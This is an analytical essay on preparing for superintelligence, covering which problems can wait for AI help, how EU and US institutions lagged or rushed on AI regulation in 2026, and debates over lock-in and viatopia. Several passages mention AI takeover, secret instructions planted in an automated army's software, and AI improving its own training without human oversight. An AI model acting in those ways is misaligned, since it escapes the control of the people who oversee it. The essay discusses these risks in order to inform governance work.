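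Even when superintelligence will eventually solve a problem, early work can affect how much it helps. Collecting good data now, or turning a vague policy problem into precise questions, could let AI start on the problem sooner. During an intelligence explosion, saving a few months could be very valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Secure systems and simpler purchasing rules would help, although officials may still ignore AI advice they dislike, since they already choose many human advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

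The AI's character also matters. Shulman's imagined pandemic adviser succeeded by showing a president how a better policy would help him win re-election. A more obliging adviser might also explain how to hide the deaths until after the vote, while a stricter one might refuse to help with anything that served only the president. Developers choose between these characters when they write specifications for their models, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to settle the hard cases in advance. For example, if an AI has instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the president, the developer must decide how confident the AI should be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it.

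Early decisions also affect whether superintelligent advice goes only to the heads of the AI companies or to everyone with an internet connection. A small group with sole access would be hard to hold to account, but giving everyone unrestricted access could spread instructions for making bioweapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access with dangerous knowledge held back, which somebody would have to arrange before release.

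### Problems that can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some preparation has little value today. They expect advanced nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late in the period of rapid progress, when much better AI help will probably be available. Religious believers, for example, might use the second technology to make themselves almost incapable of losing their faith. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to study these technologies, because they could affect problems that come sooner.

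Their main example of reasonable waiting, the search for new drugs, only partly supports waiting. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that even if AI invented thousands of amazing drugs, they would still have to go through human trials and regulatory approval. A health ministry could therefore sensibly leave the search to future AI but reform its trials now. Most large problems similarly include some tasks that can wait and others that can't, so it is better to judge each task separately.

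### A test, applied to four cases

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conditions become three questions to ask about any task:

1. Will people need the result before AI can do the task well?
2. Will a chance to act disappear before then, because a precedent takes hold, the work takes years, or people find out who will win?
3. Would early work make AI help come sooner, improve it, or get it to the right people?

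If every answer is no, waiting is reasonable. The table shows how four problems divide.

| Problem | Do now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Limit who can command powerful AI | Redesign democracy for the long run |
| A new pathogen | Build detection systems and stockpile protective equipment | Design treatments for unknown diseases |
| Claims in space | Agree on temporary limits | Divide the resources permanently |
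| Legal status of digital minds | Research the question and set minimal protections | Settle their full political and economic rights |

**Seizure of power.** This is the clearest case against waiting, whatever the right safeguards turn out to be. A dictator with obedient AI soldiers and officials would no longer depend on people who might abandon him. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could also seize an automated army through a cyberattack, or through secret instructions that an insider had planted in its software. None of this requires superintelligence, so people may need protection before superintelligence can provide it. If that protection fails, whoever takes power will control the superintelligence too. It is also easiest to agree that nobody should take over before anyone knows who could.

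**A new pathogen.** MacAskill and Moorhouse think engineered pathogens could be far more lethal than the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and that rapid progress would make them cheaper and easier to produce. AI might design a vaccine just as quickly, but a government would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to everyone, while an attacker only has to release the pathogen once. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, installing lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light, and building systems that detect new pathogens. These measures work against many different diseases, so a government can prepare without knowing which one is coming. Filling warehouses and fitting lamps takes years, so even an excellent plan would come too late if it arrived during an outbreak.

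**Claims in space.** Large-scale space industry will probably come later than the dangers of coups and pathogens, so the case for acting early rests mainly on precedent. *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs* describes 2027 as pivotal because UN work on space resources, lunar activities and the long-term sustainability of space activities comes together that year. Ünüvar reports that the working group on space resources planned six meetings between September 2026 and its parent subcommittee's session in April 2027. But the Secure World Foundation notes that the full committee's 2026 session ended without an agreed agenda for 2027.

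The precedents may be weaker than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. For most of the Outer Space Treaty's history, nobody could make money by breaking it. A non-binding principle might not restrain a company that could earn trillions from an asteroid.

Acting too late could have permanent consequences beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the minimum energy needed to send ten billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute. They also think that whoever reached a star system first could defend it fairly easily. This strengthens the case for their suggested early pause on settlement probes.

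The case for waiting is unusually good for the legal status of digital minds, because a superintelligence might help people understand both consciousness and fair representation. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that ordinary political rules may not fit beings that can copy themselves. If each running copy of an AI had a vote, an AI could win an election by copying itself faster than the others.

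However, companies may create conscious AI systems before anyone has worked this out. Companies will have commercial reasons to make some systems seem human, and to train others to deny having feelings or to prefer serving people. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result with chicken farming. Breeders have produced meat chickens that grow around four times as fast as those of the 1950s, and farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. A practice becomes hard to end once an industry of that size depends on it.

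Training could also make the advice people are waiting for unreliable. If developers have trained an AI to deny that it is conscious, its denial is poor evidence, and its opinion on AI rights may be no better. A legislature could bar developers from training AI to give such answers, and could ban simulating living people without their consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse put research ahead of a long list of rights, because some rights would make it easier for AI systems to take power, while others might give them less reason to try.

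### If nobody can align superintelligence

These conditions all concern when aligned superintelligence will help, and a critic may reply that it never will. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and only a halt is an acceptable response to the risk. A critic who holds this view would consider drafting rules for asteroids a distraction.

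MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover first among their grand challenges, but say little about it because other people have covered it in detail. They do not claim that alignment will succeed, and the value of much of their other advice depends on the odds that it will. Compared with someone who puts the chance of alignment at 99%, someone who puts it at 40% should value preparation that helps only an aligned future about 0.4 times as much, and someone who puts it at 10% about a tenth as much. A pessimist should therefore spend much more of her effort on preventing takeover, but she has no reason to ignore a measure that takes little effort and would matter greatly if she turned out to be wrong.

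A halt would also need institutions. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, detect violations, and respond to them. They could not leave this to aligned superintelligence, because the treaty's purpose would be to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. So the pessimist may want different institutions than MacAskill and Moorhouse do, but has at least as strong a reason to want them early.

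### Could AI shorten the delays?

Another objection is that MacAskill and Moorhouse underestimate how much AI could speed up politics. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay, argues that powerful AI might end the conflicts that arise when one country rises to challenge another. Both countries would nearly always prefer some settlement to war, but the rising one cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. AI systems could negotiate the settlement, inspect one another, and control weapons under rules that neither country could later change. The essay suggests that a billion trustworthy AI systems of human ability could be enough for this, without superintelligence.

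If so, people could put off much more diplomacy than MacAskill and Moorhouse think, and the 80–20 bargain could finally be enforced. But the essay concedes that faster change makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises, and that one country might gain a decisive lead while the others were still learning to trust the AI systems. The terms would also reflect each country's power at the time of the deal. A country that had already fallen far behind could quickly reach a settlement that gave it almost nothing, when signing earlier might have secured it a fifth of the future.

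AI is likely to shorten some delays much more than others. It could search for compromises and draft a treaty in an afternoon, but a parliament would still have to ratify it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies, because of rules on data privacy and purchasing. A foreign ministry that wants AI to finish a negotiation in a week must first let it read secret documents, and getting permission could take longer than the negotiation.

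## Can institutions change as fast as AI does?

How dangerous it is for governments to act slowly depends on how much technology changes in the meantime.

### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War, including the atomic bomb, lasts about seven months. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the organisation that became the European Union all form in less than eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

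Having days to decide mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. When Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962, he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them. By the time he spoke to the nation six days later, he had chosen a naval blockade. If events had moved ten times as fast, he would have had about 14 hours. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

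Human thought and official timetables keep their ordinary speed while everything else speeds up. If they sped up too, the same history would happen sooner. Instead, Calvin Coolidge, inaugurated in March 1925, has to deal with penicillin, the hydrogen bomb and communications satellites in a single four-year term. The Cuban missile crisis comes in his last months in office, so he faces it instead of Kennedy.

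Societies have mostly improved their institutions by trial and error over human lifetimes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a compressed century would leave no time for this. But they do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

Institutions can also fall behind AI without disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, where *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do and *C*<sub>control</sub> is society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. But a society that began with strong safeguards may be safe while the gap widens, and one that began with weak safeguards may be in danger even if the gap stays the same. Nobody can calculate *G*, because the two quantities have no common unit. Still, the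 distinction between the gap's size and its growth suggests that institutions could aim to keep a safe margin wherever a mistake would be hard to reverse, rather than match AI's speed everywhere.

### Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the general problem "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that in modern societies tools and machines usually change first and the laws and customs that depend on them change later, with growing strain in between. One of his examples was factory machinery, which injured American workers for decades while courts applied liability rules from an age of small workshops. Most states did not pass workers' compensation laws until the 1910s. Ogburn's theory predicts that laws will come late, but not how late they can come before the damage is permanent.

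Faster lawmaking would not solve a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council could easily have banned cars in 1900, but had little reason to. By 1970 it knew about smog, but its residents drove to work. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. In an intelligence explosion, people might have only months between learning of a harm and losing the chance to prevent it.

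### Twenty-five years from the atomic bomb to a treaty

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. By August 1946 Congress had put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission, but international control took much longer. In June 1946 the US government proposed a world authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union opposed the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, began work in 1957. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, nearly 25 years after the first test.

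Diplomats had argued about a nuclear test ban since the 1950s, but for most of that time governments did not want an agreement. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, negotiators finished the text in under two weeks. An AI that could write a perfect treaty in a second would have saved them only days.

Though late, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did a lot of good. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and about 190 states belong to the treaty. Diplomats had time because a country needed years and a large industrial plant to make enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. But anyone can copy an AI model once its weights are public. For this reason, Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks that treaties modeled on nuclear ones may be too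 slow for AI. If an AI treaty also took 25 years while technology moved ten times faster than usual, it would come into force after 250 years' worth of ordinary technological change.

Governments also have to keep renewing such agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps control a surgical robot.

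| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect, including one on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
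| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI inside regulated products |

If the EU keeps to these dates, the main high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, because few people saw a need for them. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations.

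The European Union's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. Lawmakers delayed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, and gave two main reasons, both involving work that follows the passing of a law: the technical standards were late, and countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the law. Without the delay, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had a legal duty to control its risks but no agreed way to show that it had done so.

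The EU took 39 months to bring the Act into force, but only eight to bring in the Omnibus, which postponed the original deadline. Lawmakers separated the Omnibus from a larger package so that it would take effect before that deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. It did so with six days to spare. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act excessive, is scathing about the result in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

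That judgement is a little harsh, because the postponement leaves in place the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for the kind of AI that could lead to superintelligence. Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to respond to the recent spread of apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban on such systems from December 2026. Even so, the EU's procedures are designed for slower change. When a national authority asks the AI Office, the Commission's regulator, to act against a system under the Office's sole supervision, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In a compressed century, four months would bring more than three years' worth of ordinary technological change.

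### Fast action in Washington

The US government showed in June 2026 that a state can act within days. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on voluntary testing, then called off the ceremony hours beforehand after some phone calls.

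On 2 June, Trump signed a new version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. One clause specified that none of this authorized compulsory licensing.

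Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice to Anthropic that the programmer Willison (2026) recorded on his blog. Meanwhile OpenAI, at the government's request, had limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a wide release in early July.

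No legislature or treaty conference could have moved this fast, but the speed made the process less open. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House had published the order to Anthropic when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government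 in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key ones.

The legal footing was also weak. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created compulsory licensing without a statute, and that the June order cited none. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contends that Trump got the same result anyway, because any developer thinking of refusing a "voluntary" request now knew what had happened to Anthropic. Conner wrote this article too, for a think tank that opposes Trump on most things, so the two pieces are a single critic's view. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that without public rules nobody could catch an abuse, such as officials secretly giving one political party early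 access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

Because it moved quickly, the government also lacked expertise. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the necessary experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

Washington acted quickly because one department could use powers it already had. But it had not prepared criteria, staff or an appeals process, which take years to build but only have to be built once. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law, passed before a crisis, would let officials act in ten days while keeping them accountable.

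### The case that institutions have decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that institutions are about to run out of time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as an important technology, like electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades.

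Their argument depends on separating four stages that forecasters tend to lump together. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage is the slowest, so it limits the speed of the whole process. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many of them replaced the old steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around machines with individual motors and retrained their workers.

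Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. They cite a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported high accuracy, but it missed two thirds of cases in a study in a hospital system. Hospitals insist on long trials after a few experiences like that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence would be as powerful as people fear. They argue that humans owe their power mainly to their tools and institutions, and will have AI tools as well. Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend too much on chance. The success of AI systems in the 2026 Metaculus Cup counts somewhat against this prediction,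 although beating the entrants in an open contest is easier than beating a trained team with its own software.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm from any source and recover. They want governments to collect reports of AI incidents, train their own experts, strengthen defences such as software security, and keep many developers in business. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and the protection would fail once a single model leaked. They prefer defences where the harm would occur. A criminal who has AI write a fraudulent email, for example, still has to get it past the victim's spam filter.

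If AI spreads slowly, a law that takes seven years is tolerable. Collingridge's dilemma also becomes milder, because there is time to observe the damage before everyone depends on the technology. Makrehchi notes that printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons all eventually became governable. But those changes took decades or longer, so they provide little evidence about a change that takes months.

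### What happened in 2026

Adoption figures mostly fit the slow view. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

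OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a given fall in loss does not bring a fixed gain in usefulness, but this is still strong evidence that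 progress in the underlying technology is speeding up.

The two sets of figures are compatible, since Narayanan and Kapoor would expect laboratories to advance faster than the economy. The disagreement is over whether slow adoption protects institutions, and the Mythos affair counts somewhat against their view that it does. The US government felt it had to act because one company had one model, long before most hospitals or factories could have reorganised around it. A coup or an engineered pathogen would also need only a few people using AI. Slow adoption could even increase the danger if criminals take up AI faster than courts and hospitals do.

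Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders may use the same models. The June order contains a policy much like the ones they favour. It told officials to set up, within 30 days, a clearinghouse where companies and government would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The policy's success depends on how fast a small hospital can install a repair, so the same slow adoption limits it too.

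Adoption could also accelerate without further breakthroughs because AI is getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. By 2036, a small firm or a small criminal gang could afford what only the largest companies can buy now. Genewein and colleagues warn that newer models may need much more computing power, which would offset part of the saving. Price was also never the main obstacle to adopting electricity, since factories had to be rebuilt to use it.

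Genewein and colleagues expect that if AI progress continues past human level, there will be a series of upheavals rather than one. A legislature that needed seven years to adapt to the first might face the second before it had finished.

### Observations that would settle the question

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. The table adds the evidence from late 2026.

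| Test | Sign of a normal technology | Sign of a break | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Simple trends keep predicting performance | Predictions fail abruptly in many areas | Pretraining loss has departed from its earlier trend |
| Self-improvement | People direct and check the research | AI improves its own training without oversight | Agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, which people assign |
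| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | Unclear, since many rules are unpublished or not yet in force |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | Those limits disappear | AI labour is still expensive |
| Adjustment | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | Adoption is gradual and effects on profit are flat |

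Some of these tests matter more for institutions than others. A trend can be predictable and still move too fast for institutions to keep up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. That growth is easy to extrapolate, but no parliament works at such a pace. The adjustment test can also be falsely reassuring, because jobs and schools would look undisturbed right up to a disaster caused by a handful of people.

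Self-improvement is more informative. If OpenAI's agents stay near 25% at their worst tasks, or fail at projects that take a person weeks, human researchers will keep setting the pace and the slow view will gain support. If agents start running whole projects and progress then speeds up again, the compressed century will look much more likely. Outside software, more new drugs in trials, or a jump in the share of companies that see any effect on profit from AI, now 37%, would suggest that the frictions Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakening. Several more years of rapid progress in the laboratory without such changes would suggest that they are right about diffusion.

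The EU's deadline of 2 December 2027 is a useful test of whether governance can keep up with AI. By then, the EU's standards should be ready, its national authorities operating, and its first duties for high-risk AI systems in force. If lawmakers have to postpone again, it will be because institutions could not keep up even with AI systems that people already understood in 2021.

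## How well ordered must a society be before superintelligence arrives?

A country might have fair elections and honest courts while a fifth of its children grow up poor and voters disagree bitterly about whether that is unjust. On a demanding standard, this country is not ready for superintelligence. It should first reach a just order that its members broadly accept, because superintelligence would magnify and entrench whatever order built it. On a middle standard, it may be ready if it can keep its options open and correct its mistakes. On a minimal standard, it only has to make sure that nobody seizes control, and can leave the rest to its existing markets, taxes and competition law.

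### The case for justice first

Rawls's work supplies much of the case for the demanding standard, although he did not write about superintelligence. He held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains. If superintelligence will make one constitution permanent, people should agree on it first.

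Rawls also explained that people agree on principles of justice because they can cooperate and need to. He called the conditions that make this true the circumstances of justice: people live side by side, nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else, and goods are moderately scarce. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers how AI systems that count as persons could upset these conditions. Powerful AI might upset them even if it is not a person. For example, a landowner who needs farm workers has a reason to accept fair rules, but that reason weakens if robots work his fields and guard his gates.

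A supporter of the demanding standard can conclude that people should settle the principles while they still need one another. But principles chosen under scarcity may work badly in a world of abundance.

### The argument from lock-in

The demanding standard depends heavily on the claim that superintelligence would fix an order in place. Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in feasible, and MacAskill develops their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

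1. People give an AI the aim of enforcing a particular set of rules, such as a constitution. The AI can apply the rules to cases that their writers never imagined.
2. They store copies of the AI in many places. Digital error correction could keep the copies identical for millions of years.
3. They stop the AI systems that do the daily work from drifting away from the original aim. When a hard case comes up, they start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
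4. The institution that runs these systems has overwhelming military and economic power, so it can stop rivals from arming themselves or escaping into space.
5. The people who control the institution choose to use it in this way.
6. The order they set up therefore lasts for as long as civilisation does, or close to it.

The first three steps are technical, and the third is less secure than it looks. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests having many AI systems judge a case independently and taking a majority vote. If each of eleven systems has a 5% chance of making a random error, the majority will be wrong only about six times in a million. But voting doesn't help if all eleven have the same flaw. One reader imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, where an AI discovers a convincing but mistaken argument for a more efficient way of producing it. Every AI reasons the same way, so they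 all accept the argument, and the civilisation ends up pursuing something else. Its founders could forbid such reasoning, but they would need a filter that recognised every bad argument in advance.

Steps 4 and 5 are the weakest. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an institution is possible, but say much less about whether anyone will build it. They accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, add that nobody in history has had the dominance step 4 requires. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist largely to prevent such dominance, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why the many groups in a free society would agree to give up these protections.

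MacAskill replies that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, letting the leading group act without the others' agreement. He adds that if defence becomes much easier than attack, several countries could each lock in their own order and hold their territory indefinitely, without any one power dominating the world. As for motive, rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

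A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the terms keep doubling in length, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first. If the risk halves with each term, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% a term, the regime will eventually fall, but it still has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 10,000 years.

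MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain that value is, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Even if all six steps hold, they do not show that a society must meet the demanding standard before superintelligence arrives. If a society is about to become very hard to change, its members could try to perfect it first, or they could try to keep it open to change. Keeping it open would require much less agreement.

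### Viatopia and the long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill introduces the term "viatopia" for a society that has taken the second course. It is an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, lost hikers may not know where they should end up, but they know that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

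He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a particular ideal society, and with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. A critic asked him when aiming for viatopia would lead to actions that piecemeal reform would not. One possible answer in the essay is that a government may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to gain wisdom and security, and piecemeal reform offers no way to decide which problem matters more. But the list of primary goods doesn't settle the choice either, since it includes both abundance and safety.

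Goldstein and Salib's more technical objection is to MacAskill's formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group of virtuous people could try to seize power and steer society to a future worth 50% of the best, with a 20% chance of success. Keeping markets and democracy, by contrast, would certainly bring a future worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 0.2 × 50% = 10%, yet it offers the only chance of reaching viatopia. This is a good reason not to treat the 50% line as a target. MacAskill could compare the two plans by expected value and reject the coup without giving up the rest of his proposal.

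MacAskill and Ord had earlier promoted a more specific plan, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what kind of society would flourish most before doing anything irreversible. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes proposals that it last anywhere from centuries to a million years.

Hanson objects that large changes usually come from many small, local choices rather than a single decision that somebody could postpone. Within decades, these choices add up to changes that are impractical to undo. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global control than preventing nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib point out that a society that wanted to finish thinking before it changed would have to block even ordinary growth, because an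 economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that holding back material progress might make people worse at moral reasoning.

These objections are strong against any plan to stop a whole civilisation from changing, but much weaker against a ban on a few irreversible acts, such as the early pause on interstellar settlement probes that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Probe launches are rare and visible, and few organisations could carry them out, so stopping one would be more like stopping a nuclear test than stopping economic growth.

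### Directions instead of standards

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider which way the prospect of superintelligence should move policy from any political starting point. They don't choose an end state or set a minimum standard. Suppose a voter gives economic equality a weight of *X* today. If superintelligence brings special circumstances *Y*, she should give equality a new weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). A socialist and a libertarian start with very different values of *X*, but the same circumstances may give both a reason to move in the same direction. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change for each starting position, like an arrow at every point on a map.

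They group their recommendations, or desiderata, under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes using the technology's enormous potential soon enough for people now alive to benefit, putting more effort into AI safety, preventing catastrophic failures of global coordination and reducing turbulence. Allocation concerns who gets what. Everyone will bear some of the risk of superintelligence, which is a reason for everyone to share in the benefits. Population covers the number and treatment of digital minds, and process covers how decisions get made.

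Most of this fits the middle standard, but some of the desiderata conflict. For instance, Bostrom and colleagues say that preventing a global catastrophe could involve favouring paths that give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. The same advantage would let that actor take over the world. They identify both considerations but don't say how to weigh them.

They also argue that markets alone may not be enough, because countries that protect digital workers from mistreatment may lose business to countries that don't. This competition could erode the protections everywhere.

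### Markets, taxes and competition law

Goldstein and Salib are much more optimistic about existing institutions. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best system, even for a future of space colonies and superintelligent AI. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who identified real pressures towards lower wages and concentrated capital but wrongly predicted they would end in crisis. In their account, property rights and freedom of contract allowed industry to grow, and democratic governments then built welfare states for the people who would have missed out.

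Their case for markets rests partly on information. People often cannot describe what they know or want, and reveal it only when they choose between real products at real prices. An AI planner might still lack this information, even if it could process far more data than the Soviet Union's planners could. Their case against oligarchy rests on trade and competition. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its global market today.

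Ord challenged a simpler version of this view in an online discussion of viatopia. Another participant had suggested that markets without failures would maximise social welfare, so governments would only need to ensure that there was more than one superintelligence and tax activities that harm third parties. Ord replied that this misreads the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The first is that markets without failures reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Such an outcome can still be terrible, because if one person lives in splendour and eight billion in misery, the eight billion may be unable to gain without that person losing something.

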